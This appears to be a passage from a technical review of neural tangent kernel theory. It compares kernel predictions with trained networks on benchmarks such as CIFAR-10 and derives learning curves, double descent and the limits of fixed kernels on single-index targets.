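Kernel regression uses a similarity for every pair of training examples, so the computation it requires grows at least with the square of the dataset's size. It is therefore most practical for small datasets. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019) tested the NTK on 90 classification datasets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection. None had more than 5,000 examples, and half had fewer than about 600. The NTK had the best average accuracy, slightly ahead of random forests (averages of many decision trees), previously the strongest method on this benchmark.

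In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison, changing only how they chose each method's settings. They averaged over four splits of the data, whereas Arora and colleagues had used a single split, which is a noisy way to choose when there are only a few hundred examples. Both kernels improved, and the NTK lost its lead over the Gaussian kernel, a decades-old similarity function that depends only on the distance between two inputs.

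| Classifier | Arora and colleagues (one split) | Shankar and colleagues (four splits) |
|---|---|---|
| NTK | 81.95% | 83.2% |
| Random forest | 81.56% | not tested |
| Gaussian kernel | 81.03% | 83.4% |
| Network of width 512, NTK scaling | 81.02% | not tested |

These experiments used the NTK in a support vector machine, a kernel classifier that minimises a different loss from kernel regression. Arora and colleagues noted that nobody had shown such a classifier to be equivalent to an infinitely wide network. Its accuracy therefore shows that the kernel is a useful tool, but supports the theory only indirectly.

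Comparing the kernel with finite networks comes closer to testing the theory. On all 90 datasets, the accuracy of the width-512 networks was within 5 points of the NTK's, whereas random forests differed from the networks by as much as 20 points. The kernel therefore seems to describe networks of ordinary width reasonably well when data are scarce. But similar accuracy is weaker evidence than similar predictions, since two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes on different examples.

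Arora and colleagues compared a convolutional NTK with the residual network ResNet-34 on small subsets of CIFAR-10. With 320 training images, the kernel reached 36.6% accuracy and the network 33.2%. With 1,280 images, the network led by 49.1% to 48.9%, and on the full dataset convolutional NTKs trail comparable networks by 6 to 8 percentage points. The kernel's advantage on small subsets also depends on how the network is trained. Shankar and colleagues found that a simple convolutional network did much worse than the NTK on these subsets, but did better once they added batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations across each batch of examples.

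The NTK also helped when used to classify features from an ordinary network. Arora and colleagues took features from a ResNet-50 trained on the large ImageNet image collection and trained a new classifier on them with one to eight positive examples per class. Replacing the usual linear classifier with a convolutional NTK raised average precision by about 1 point with features from the last block of layers and by up to about 4 points with features from a middle block. In one case, it rose from 21.5 to 25.1. The kernel was fixed, but it used features that the ResNet had learned.

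### How many examples does a function need?

Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that the linearisation proofs cover random test points as well as training points, so the test error of a lazy network is close to that of its linearisation. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) derives formulas for the average test error of kernel regression as a function of the number of examples. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) derives them more simply and gives the simpler form used here.

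The first step is to break the kernel into parts:

$$k(x,x')=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(x').$$

The functions $\phi_i$ are the kernel's eigenfunctions, or modes. They correspond to the kernel matrix's error patterns on a training set, but are defined over the whole distribution of inputs. The average of $\phi_i(x)^2$ over inputs is 1, and the average of $\phi_i(x)\phi_j(x)$ is 0 for different modes. The target function is also a sum of modes, $\sum_i v_i\phi_i(x)$, with coefficients $v_i$.

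Suppose there are $m$ training examples. Averaged over random training sets, kernel regression recovers a fraction $L_i$ of each coefficient:

$$L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad\text{where }\kappa\text{ solves}\qquad m=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the ridge, a number added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix so that the prediction doesn't have to fit noisy data exactly. The number $\kappa$ acts as a threshold, which falls as the number of examples grows. Kernel regression recovers modes with eigenvalues far above $\kappa$ almost completely and modes with eigenvalues far below it hardly at all.

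Without a ridge, the fractions sum to exactly $m$, and the proof is short. Kernel regression maps the target's coefficients to the prediction's coefficients by a linear map $T$. Every prediction is a combination of the $m$ functions $k(x,x_1),\dots,k(x,x_m)$, so $T$ has rank $m$. Kernel regression returns a prediction unchanged when it is used as the new target, so $T^2=T$. The recovered fractions sum to the trace of $T$, which equals its rank $m$ because $T^2=T$. Simon and colleagues call this a conservation law. A kernel can recover one function better only by recovering others worse, so no kernel is good for all targets.

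The average squared error on new data is

$$E=\frac{m}{m-\sum_iL_i^2}\Big(\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2+\epsilon^2\Big),$$

where $\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, including the test labels. The bracket contains the noise and the parts of the target that the kernel fails to recover. The factor in front is always greater than 1 and measures how much fitting the training points exaggerates both.

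For a kernel with eigenvalues $1/i^2$, no ridge and no noise, the sum over modes is very nearly $\pi/(2\sqrt\kappa)-\tfrac12$. With ten examples, this sum must equal 10, so $\sqrt\kappa=\pi/21$ and $\kappa\approx0.022$. With 100 examples, $\kappa$ falls to about 0.00024. The table gives the error when the target is a single mode, scaled so that predicting zero everywhere has an error of 1.

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Recovered, 10 examples | Error | Recovered, 100 examples | Error |
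|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98% | 0.0009 | 99.98% | below 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 64% | 0.25 | 99.4% | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 31% | 0.91 | 97.6% | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 10% | 1.54 | 91% | 0.016 |

With ten examples, the fractions for the first ten modes sum to about 6.2, and the remaining 3.8 is spread thinly over all the later modes. The error on mode 20 is worse than that of predicting zero, because at only ten points a rapidly varying function looks like a mixture of smoother ones, and the kernel gives smoother functions more weight. Simon and colleagues derived a condition for when the first few examples make predictions worse in this way. With eigenvalues $1/i^2$, this condition holds for every mode except the first.

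### The order in which functions are learned

Spectral bias is the tendency of a learning method to fit some components of a target before others. Under a constant kernel, errors in modes with large eigenvalues shrink first. As the dataset grows, the learning-curve formulas give the same ordering, because each new example lowers the threshold $\kappa$ and brings more modes above it.

The stages become sharp in high dimensions. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the modes of a fully connected network's NTK are polynomials sorted by degree. Bordelon and colleagues found that with on the order of $d^{\,l}$ examples, kernel regression has learned the components of degree below $l$, is still learning those of degree $l$, and has learned none of higher degree. In 100 dimensions, a linear component takes on the order of 100 examples, a quadratic one 10,000 and a cubic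 one a million. They reported that their formulas fitted experiments on synthetic data and MNIST very well, both for kernel regression with the NTK and for wide, deep networks trained by gradient descent.

Simon and colleagues tested their formulas on artificial inputs (points on a circle, strings of bits and points on a sphere) and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In all cases, the formulas agreed well with the results of both NTK regression and ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 500. In one experiment they still worked for networks only 20 neurons wide, which is far from the infinite-width limit. The average learning curve may therefore be less sensitive to width than the detailed trajectory is. But the tasks were simple, and all the networks were fully connected.

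The conservation law also predicts what kernels can't learn. The parity function returns whether a string of $d$ bits has an even or odd number of ones. For a fully connected NTK and odd $d$, parity has the smallest eigenvalue in a family of $2^{d-1}$ modes. The recovered fractions sum to at most $m$, the number of training examples, so the fraction for parity is at most $m/2^{d-1}$. With 21 bits, getting the error below 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

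Simon and colleagues also used the theory to explain the "deep bootstrap", which Nakkiran and colleagues had found in ordinary networks. When training stops after a given number of steps, the test error hardly depends on the size of the training set, unless the network has already fitted all its training data. Stopping early acts much like a ridge of size $\delta=m/\tau$, where $\tau$ is an effective training time. While $\tau$ is well below $1/\kappa_0$, where $\kappa_0$ is the threshold without a ridge, $\kappa$ is roughly $1/\tau$ whatever the number of examples. Later in training, $\kappa$ settles at $\kappa_0$, and only more data can lower the error. For eigenvalues $1/i^2$, this change happens around $\tau=45$ with ten examples and around 4,100 with a hundred.

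To support this explanation, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared its error curves with those of kernel regression on two-class MNIST data. In both cases, the curves for different dataset sizes overlapped at first and separated later. The formulas closely predicted the kernel's curves. The ResNet's curves are only similar in shape, since the two models had different tasks and nobody calculated the ResNet's errors from a kernel.

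### Double descent

In many modern models, test error falls as the number of parameters grows, rises to a peak when the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Classical statistics predicts the first fall, and a rise as the model begins to fit noise, but not the second fall. The full pattern is called double descent, and it also occurs in linear models.

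The factor $m/(m-\sum_iL_i^2)$ explains the peak. It becomes very large when kernel regression recovers about $m$ modes completely and almost nothing else, because $\sum_iL_i^2$ is then close to $m$. The simplest case is a model with $p$ features that all have the same eigenvalue. Without a ridge, the factor equals $m/(m-p)$ if there are fewer features than examples and $p/(p-m)$ if there are more. With 100 examples whose labels are pure noise, the test error as a multiple of the noise variance is:

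| Features | 50 | 90 | 99 | 101 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2 | 10 | 100 | 101 | 11 | 2 | 1.1 |

At exactly 100 features, the formula gives an infinite error because the model has just enough features to fit every noisy label exactly, which usually requires huge weights. With more features, many exact fits exist, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, which spreads the noise over many features. A ridge also removes the peak. At 100 features, a ridge of 1% of the kernel's average diagonal entry reduces the error to about 5.5 times the noise variance.

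A kernel with infinitely many modes has such a peak only if its eigenvalues drop sharply near the $m$-th one. With eigenvalues $1/i^2$ and no ridge, the factor stays below 2 for any number of examples.

In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) fitted polynomials of increasing degree to real targets, both smooth and kinked curves. With fewer polynomials than at the peak, the test error depended strongly on their number. With far more, any large number worked well, because the usual scaling of these polynomials favours low degrees and the fit uses high degrees mostly for the leftover noise. They write that these results carry over almost unchanged to lazy networks, but that networks in practice often train far from that limit. The calculation therefore explains double descent in linear models and lazy networks, and offers a plausible mechanism for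 it in ordinary networks.

### From known eigenvalues to natural data

The conservation law is a theorem, but the error formulas are not fully proved. Simon and colleagues assume that replacing the kernel's features with independent Gaussian variables that have the same statistics does not change the test error. Bordelon and colleagues derived equivalent formulas in two other approximate ways. One treats the number of examples as continuous and averages the numerator and denominator of a fraction separately, and the other uses the replica method from statistical physics. The formulas are credible for kernel regression on data like those tested because the derivations agree with the experiments.

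The formulas also require the kernel's eigenvalues on the actual distribution of inputs and the target's coefficient on every mode. Mathematicians can calculate the modes exactly for points on a sphere. For images, Simon and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues and coefficients numerically from a large sample of labelled data. These estimates are enough to check the theory, but the theory explains a learning curve from a detailed description of the task and can't predict one from the architecture alone.

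Simon and colleagues also cite a test on more realistic kernels. Wei and others compared very similar equations with kernel regression on CIFAR-100, using the empirical NTKs of residual networks, and found excellent agreement. These kernels came from practical architectures, but the models being tested were still kernel machines.

By 2026, theorists regarded kernel regression as one of the solved cases. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list it among the exactly solvable settings that can give intuition about realistic systems, as the harmonic oscillator does in physics. They also write that data distributions are complex and that no one has yet found a simple way to characterise them. Deriving learning curves for natural data would require such a characterisation, even with a fixed kernel.

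## Where do real networks depart from the kernel predictions?

Real networks depart from the kernel predictions most clearly in how quickly they improve with more data. On a fixed dataset, whether the network or the kernel does better depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, infinite-width kernels beat ordinary fully connected networks but lose to good convolutional ones. As the dataset grows, error falls faster for convolutional networks than for their kernels, and the networks' empirical NTK keeps improving for most of training. Some of the difference comes from the learning rate and other training choices, and not every experiment separates their effects from those of feature learning.

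### An exact kernel for convolutional networks

Early tests of the kernel on images relied on approximations, so a poor score could be the fault of the approximation rather than the kernel. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient exact algorithm for computing the NTK of convolutional ReLU networks.

The fully connected case shows how such a calculation works. Take two inputs of length 1 with inner product $\rho$, and start with $K=\rho$. Each hidden layer then updates both numbers:

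$$K\leftarrow h'(\rho)\,K+h(\rho),\qquad \rho\leftarrow h(\rho),$$

$$h(\rho)=\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)}{\pi},\qquad h'(\rho)=1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}.$$

The term $h(\rho)$ comes from the weights that multiply the new layer's activations. The term $h'(\rho)K$ is the contribution of earlier layers, reduced because a ReLU neuron passes on a change only when it is active. With one hidden layer, $K$ is 0.32 for two perpendicular inputs and 2 for an input compared with itself.

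A convolutional network needs a similar calculation for pairs of pixel positions. If the network uses global average pooling, which averages its features over the whole image before the output, the calculation has to keep all these pairs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 1,024 pixels each, so the full matrix has about 60 million rows. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, estimate that the calculation typically takes around 1,200 GPU-hours.

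The kernel of an 11-layer network with pooling reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 10 points better than the best earlier Gaussian process with a fixed kernel and about 6 points worse than the matching finite network. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (Samarin, Roth and Belius, 2020) lists the corresponding results for 21-layer networks. With pooling, the network reached 83.3% and the kernel 77.1%; without it, the network reached 75.6% and the kernel 64.1%.

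Arora and colleagues trained the finite networks without batch normalisation or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), so neither can explain the gap. This makes the comparison fair to the kernel, but it understates the gap between the kernel and ordinary networks, which use both.

The exact calculation also removes an error that affects several other experiments. Arora and colleagues found that linearising a finite network could lower its accuracy by 5 points on the easy task of telling airplanes from cars. A finite network's features at initialisation are a random sample of those in the infinite-width kernel, and at practical widths the sample is rather poor. A linearised finite network can therefore do badly even on a task where the infinite-width kernel does well.

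### Matched comparisons on CIFAR-10

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues started close to the theory's assumptions, with squared loss, a small constant learning rate and no regularisation. They then changed the training choices and measured how each change affected three architectures.

| Architecture | Ahead at the start | Effect of other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers of width 2,048 | Kernel | The network draws level only after averaging over several random starts |
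| Convolutional, 8 layers of 512 channels, no pooling | Kernel | The network overtakes with weight decay and early stopping |
| The same with global average pooling | Network | Whitening the images brings the kernel within 1–2 points, but averaged networks clearly beat it |

Whitening is a preprocessing step that reduces the correlations between pixels. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

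The fully connected networks did worse than the kernel mainly because of noise from their random initialization, which the kernel formula averages out. Averaging several networks removed most of this noise and closed the gap. Networks with pooling already did better than the kernel, and averaging increased their lead, so noise can't explain the difference.

Training choices that break the theory's assumptions usually helped. A learning rate above the critical value makes even a wide network leave the region around its initialisation and settle where the loss curves less sharply. This added about 1 point for fully connected and pooled networks with the standard parameterisation, and about 2 points with the NTK parameterisation. Weight decay added another 1 or 2 points. It pulls the weights towards zero, while the ridge in kernel regression corresponds to pulling them towards their starting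 values.

More awkwardly for the theory, Lee and colleagues found that, after careful tuning, the covariance kernel of the Gaussian process usually outperformed the NTK on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. The Gaussian process kernel describes a network in which only the output layer learns, whereas the NTK includes the hidden layers, so lazy training of the hidden layers brought little benefit in these tests.

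They also linearised the pooled network and trained the linearised version for more than ten million steps. Its training accuracy stayed below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%, worse than both the nonlinear network and the infinite-width kernel. Pooling makes the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix much more unequal, by a factor equal to the number of pixels, so some errors take about a thousand times longer to disappear. Solving the kernel equations directly avoids this slow training but requires 64-bit arithmetic, because 32-bit rounding errors already affect the pooled kernel at around 10,000 images.

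### Harder tasks and wider networks

Samarin and colleagues tested whether the kernel describes networks used in practice. They took LeNet, an early digit classifier, and AlexNet, which helped start the deep learning boom, and compared each with its linearisation. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ten snake classes from ImageNet. They also made LeNet up to 60 times wider and AlexNet up to 4 times wider, the most their hardware could hold.

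| Width | Task | Linearised model | Full network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Digits (LeNet on MNIST) | 93.2% | 99.2% | 6.0 |
| Standard | Small photographs (LeNet on CIFAR-10) | 42.3% | 62.5% | 20.2 |
| Standard | Snakes (AlexNet) | 35.2% | 53.8% | 18.6 |
| 60 times wider | Digits (LeNet on MNIST) | 98.9% | 99.4% | 0.5 |
| 60 times wider | Small photographs (LeNet on CIFAR-10) | 65.6% | 78.8% | 13.2 |
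| 4 times wider | Snakes (AlexNet) | 39.2% | 57.0% | 17.8 |

The table is better evidence that large gaps remain on both harder datasets than that the gap grows with difficulty. In the widened networks, the gap rises from 0.5 to 13 to 18 points as the task gets harder, but at standard width it is slightly larger on CIFAR-10 than on the snakes. The snake experiments also used a different architecture and much less widening, so the table can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Each result comes from a single run, and with only 500 test images the snake accuracies have a sampling error of about 2 points.

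Samarin and colleagues found that even on MNIST, the outputs of the standard LeNet and its linearisation on individual images diverged from the first training steps, although both models started from the same weights and saw the same sequence of batches. Wider versions of LeNet stayed closer to their linearisations.

The comparison holds the architecture and loss fixed and omits dropout (the random switching-off of neurons) from AlexNet, but slow training still affects the results. The linearised AlexNet classified only 54.7% of its own training images correctly, despite having about 60 million parameters and only 13,000 images to fit. Raising its learning rate tenfold reduced the gap from about 25 points to 18. The standard linearised LeNet is also short of parameters on CIFAR-10, where fitting ten outputs for each of 50,000 images means satisfying 500,000 equations with about 60,000 parameters.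 Samarin and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to feature learning, but acknowledged that a much smaller learning rate might have improved the match.

### Why the rate of improvement matters

A comparison at one dataset size can also give the wrong impression because the ranking may change with more data, as it did when Arora and colleagues tested convolutional kernels on small samples of CIFAR-10. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared whole learning curves. Over a wide range of dataset sizes $m$, the test error is roughly

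$$E(m)\approx A\,m^{-\beta}.$$

The constant $A$ sets the overall level of the error, and the exponent $\beta$ sets how fast it falls. Their fitted formula also corrects for the best accuracy a given network can reach. They trained a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layers to tell dogs from horses on many artificial images that resemble CIFAR-10. They compared it with its infinite-width NTK and its empirical NTK at initialisation.

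| Model | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 9.6 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

With the measured exponents, the ratio of the infinite-width kernel's error to the network's grows by 24% for every tenfold increase in data. To match the improvement a network gets from ten times as much data, the kernel needs about 28 times as much. If the curves continue in this way, any lead the kernel has on small datasets must eventually disappear. If a kernel instead had the network's exponent but always made 1.5 times as many errors, it would need 3.75 times as much data to match the network at every dataset size. A theory of that kernel would correctly describe how the network's error depends on data, apart from one constant.

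### Width, optimiser and learning rate

Vyas and colleagues gave the network and both kernels the same optimiser, learning rate (below the critical value) and other settings. They used the NTK parameterisation so that all three models have the same infinite-width limit. They then varied one condition at a time.

| Condition | Network exponent | Infinite-width NTK exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 0.307 | 0.213 |
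| 16 channels | 0.276 | 0.213 |
| 1,024 channels | 0.279 | 0.213 |
| Full dataset at every step | 0.294 | 0.213 |
| No momentum | 0.310 | 0.213 |
| Training to convergence | 0.292 | 0.219 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 | 0.213 |

Momentum, random batches and early stopping evidently don't explain the difference, and neither does numerical precision. The kernels used 64-bit arithmetic and the networks 32-bit, but a 64-bit network trained as a check had a slightly lower error. On a second task, deciding whether a house number's digit is odd or even, the exponents were 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.19 for the empirical kernel.

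The learning rate is a more serious confound. At the lowest rate tested, the network's exponent fell to about that of the kernels, so in this setting much of its advantage depended on taking steps of a practical size. Vyas and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the test at other widths or at still lower rates. The network still beat both kernels on a small synthetic task, at a rate low enough that lowering it further didn't change the result. They concluded that large steps help but may not be necessary for an advantage, and called for more evidence on natural data.

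Since all three models agree at infinite width, making a network wider must eventually remove its advantage over the kernels. Vyas and colleagues tested this with 4,000 training images. The network's error first fell with width, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The empirical NTK's error kept falling towards the same value. The effect was stronger on the digit task, with 1,000 training images and up to 4,096 channels. The best networks in these experiments had intermediate widths, where the kernel approximation was poor.

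### A kernel that keeps changing

One could try to rescue the kernel description by computing the kernel after the network has trained for a while. Researchers call the empirical NTK at the end of training the after-kernel. Vyas and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that kernel regression with the after-kernel, fitted to the network's training examples, does about as well as the network. They left the trained network's output out of the model, so the regression didn't simply reproduce the network's correct answers. The change in the kernel is therefore enough to explain the network's better accuracy.

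The network's kernel keeps improving as the training set grows, so feature learning cannot be treated as a short preliminary stage after which the ordinary theory applies. One experiment trained networks on between 1,000 and 1,024,000 examples and fitted each after-kernel to only 500 examples. The after-kernel's accuracy kept improving as the network's training set grew. Another took the after-kernels from 16,000 and 64,000 examples and measured how each improved when fitted to more data. The exponents were 0.103 and 0.097, lower even than at initialisation. These kernels already contain information from thousands of labelled images, so they start with a lower error and have less to gain. Neither could reproduce the network's learning curve, because the network's own kernel continues to improve with more data.

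Researchers also disagree about how the kernel changes over time. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the empirical NTK and the geometry of the loss during training. Vyas and colleagues cite this study for the hypothesis that the kernel changes rapidly for a few epochs (passes through the training data) and then more slowly. To test this, they extracted the kernel at many points during training on 64,000 images and fitted each version to the whole training set.

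For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the kernel hardly changed and the network behaved like its linearisation. The network then diverged from its linearisation, and the error of the extracted kernel fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes until epoch 32, when the network had fitted over 95% of its training data. Vyas and colleagues regard this as compatible with the earlier measurements, which used ordinary axes. If an error falls as $t^{-0.3}$, it drops by 19% between epochs 1 and 2 but by less than 1% between epochs 31 and 32. On ordinary axes, the kernel then appears to have settled, although the error is still falling along the same curve.

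Adding the next term of the Taylor expansion gives a quadratic model, whose kernel can change in a limited way. This model also failed to match the network's exponent.

### Optimisation, uncertainty and forgetting

Researchers have used kernel theory to predict accuracy and to design algorithms. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested three such uses.

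The optimisation test concerned natural gradient descent, a method that uses information about curvature and should converge very quickly on a nearly linear model. An existing guarantee requires the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the initial kernel matrix to be positive, which was easy to achieve. It also requires

$$\frac{3\,\|J_\theta-J_{\theta_0}\|}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\le\frac12$$

for all parameters $\theta$ within a certain distance of the start, where $J_\theta$ is the matrix of the outputs' gradients on the training examples. Wenger and colleagues sampled parameters at that distance, and a single violation is enough to rule out the guarantee. A network with one hidden layer violated the condition on a problem with 16 data points, even at a width of 10 million. In theory the change in $J$ shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$, so a millionfold increase in width reduces it only by a factor of ten. For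 a wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the left-hand side was many orders of magnitude too large, and more data made it worse. This rules out the kernel-based explanation for fast convergence, though the method could still be fast for other reasons.

For uncertainty, they used bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the reward of the one it chose. A common rule picks the action with the highest value of

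$$\text{predicted reward}+\gamma\times\text{uncertainty}.$$

A large $\gamma$ favours actions whose rewards are poorly known. Kernel theory gives a value of $\gamma$ with a near-optimal guarantee, but for practical networks this value quickly became so large that the program did almost nothing except explore. Its results were often no better than random choice, and increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A constant $\gamma$ of 0.01 worked best, and a standard Bayesian method for estimating the scale of the uncertainty came close without knowing the best constant in advance. All these rules used the empirical NTK to estimate uncertainty, so the failure lies in the theoretical value of $\gamma$ and doesn't show that the kernel's uncertainty estimates are useless.

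The remaining test concerned catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new tasks. A lazy network's weights hardly move, and earlier experiments had suggested that wide networks forget less. Wenger and colleagues found the same in small two-layer networks trained on rotated digits, where the weights also moved relatively less as width increased. Wide residual networks trained on image tasks for only a few epochs also forgot less as width increased, but mainly because they had learned less. When Wenger and colleagues trained them to convergence on each task, forgetting no longer fell with width, and the weights moved a long way even at widths beyond those in common use. Stopping early could easily have made incomplete training look like lazy training.

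### The case against weak optimisers

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that the absence of feature learning can't fully explain why NTK models do badly. He attributes at least part of their poor performance to plain gradient descent, which the standard construction imitates. Most modern models instead use optimisers such as Adam, which averages recent gradients and adapts the step size to their magnitude.

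He trained a six-layer transformer on web text and replaced its fully connected blocks with alternatives. A standard NTK did worse than a block of the same size whose hidden weights were frozen at random values. Neither could learn features within the block, so feature learning there can't explain the difference. An NTK built to imitate a variant of Adam closely tracked the frozen block across a range of widths.

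This result supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Sernau's version of the NTK explicitly freezes the hidden weights, which leaves only the output layer's contribution to the kernel. The frozen block and the Adam-like NTK both train an output layer on fixed random features with nearly the same optimiser, so one would expect them to agree. He did not show that the performance converges to that of a block with trainable hidden weights, which he left to future work, and he called the experiments cursory.

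His theoretical argument is that an infinitely wide layer already contains neurons with every possible setting of the hidden weights, so moving some neurons towards a useful setting has the same effect as giving more output weight to the neurons already there. This shows that the fixed features can express the same functions. But training must also find a good function from limited data, and proofs show that fixed kernels can need many more examples to do this.

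Weak optimisers can't explain the image results either. Vyas and colleagues trained both the networks and the kernels with ordinary gradient descent, and the networks kept their better exponent even without momentum. Adam may add to the gap in language models, but a substantial gap exists without it.

### Width and depth reconsidered

In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) question whether features stay fixed in the lazy regime. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on a sample of text and measured how far the last hidden layer moved.

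| | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the whole layer's change | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in a single neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 |

They point out that the change in the whole layer doesn't vanish even though individual neurons stay close to their starting values. They also prove that the inner product of the layer's activations on two inputs changes during training, and conclude that the distinction between lazy training and feature learning may be too simple.

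The standard theory already allows for much of this. If each of $n$ activations moves by order $1/\sqrt n$, the layer's total change has length of order one, but the activation vector has length of order $\sqrt n$, so the relative change still vanishes. The inner product also changes by order one but has size of order $n$. The kernel depends on the inner product divided by $n$, which stays constant in the limit. The measurements are also hard to interpret, because the largest single-neuron change rose with width when it should have fallen, and two widths aren't enough to find out why.

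The other half of their paper concerns depth. As the number of layers grows, the NTK loses its ability to tell inputs apart. The recursion for fully connected ReLU networks shows this when one divides each similarity by that of an input with itself:

| Inner product of the inputs | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.25 |

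In the limit, every pair of distinct inputs is equally similar. Kernel regression on $m$ examples then makes the same prediction for every new input, the sum of the training answers divided by $m+3$, which is close to their average when $m$ is large.

St-Arnaud and colleagues show how to avoid this collapse by increasing the depth slowly as the dataset grows and stopping training early. With more data, a new input tends to have closer neighbours in the training set, and a kernel of moderate depth can still distinguish them from the rest. Early stopping prevents the smallest eigenvalues from making the prediction unstable. The analysis applies when the width is much larger than the depth, and it concerns the stability of the kernel's predictions rather than their accuracy relative to trained networks. St-Arnaud and colleagues recommend the NTK as a baseline and as a stand-in for networks too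 wide to train.

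## What can a network that learns features do that a fixed kernel cannot?

A network that learns features can use the labels to find which input directions matter and give them more weight, whereas a fixed kernel weights directions the same way whatever the labels are. If the target depends on one unknown direction in a thousand dimensions, feature learning can reduce the number of examples needed from hundreds of millions to a million or fewer. It also changes which function the model learns when many functions fit the training data perfectly. The advantage can disappear when the data or the architecture already favour the right directions, and some targets are hard to learn even for networks that learn features.

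### One direction among a thousand

Suppose each input $x$ has $d=1{,}000$ coordinates and the answer depends only on the input's position along one unknown direction $u$:

$$y=\varphi(u\cdot x).$$

Statisticians call this a single-index model. The only unknowns are the 1,000 numbers in $u$ and a one-variable curve $\varphi$, which gives a rough first estimate of a few thousand examples to learn it. Suppose the curve is $\varphi(z)=z^3-3z$. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, this cubic is almost uncorrelated with every linear or quadratic function of $x$, so no such function predicts it noticeably better than always guessing zero.

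The NTK of a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights is rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating two inputs together doesn't change their similarity. Such a kernel has no bias towards $u$ over any other direction. In 1,000 dimensions there are 167,166,000 independent cubic modes, all with the same eigenvalue, so kernel regression recovers the same fraction of each. The conservation law for kernel regression limits the sum of the recovered fractions to the number of examples. With a million examples, the kernel recovers at most 0.6% of the target on average, and its squared error is at least 98.8% of the error from predicting zero everywhere.

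Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved a more general limit in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. They assume that the inputs are uniform on a sphere and that the labels are any fixed function of the input plus independent noise. With fewer than $d^{\,k-\delta}$ examples, for some $\delta>0$, no rotation-invariant kernel method can beat the best polynomial of degree $k-1$ in high dimensions. For the cubic target, that polynomial is essentially zero, so the kernel needs $d^3$ examples, or a billion, ignoring constants. Misiakiewicz and Montanari place the transition more precisely near $d^k/k!$, about 170 million here. The 2019 bound holds for each fixed target, not only for the worst case, and it covers fully connected networks of any depth in the lazy regime.

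Ghorbani and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, a linearised two-layer network with fewer than about $d^2$ neurons, where $d$ is the input dimension, can't beat always predicting zero on a purely cubic target. In simulations with 30 and 50 dimensions, linearised networks failed on a sum of such cubics, while a network whose neurons pointed along the coordinate axes had a much lower error. The researchers chose those directions knowing the target, so the simulations show that a good network exists but not that training would find it.

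The kernel's disadvantage depends on the shape of $\varphi$. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that if $\varphi$ is not a polynomial, a lazy network cannot learn the target completely from any number of examples polynomial in $d$. But the remaining error can be small. When the target is a single ReLU neuron, its linear part accounts for 73% of the variance and its quadratic part for another 23%. A suitable kernel could explain nearly 97% of the variance with somewhat more than $d^2$ examples, and only the last 3% would require vastly more.

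### How training finds the direction

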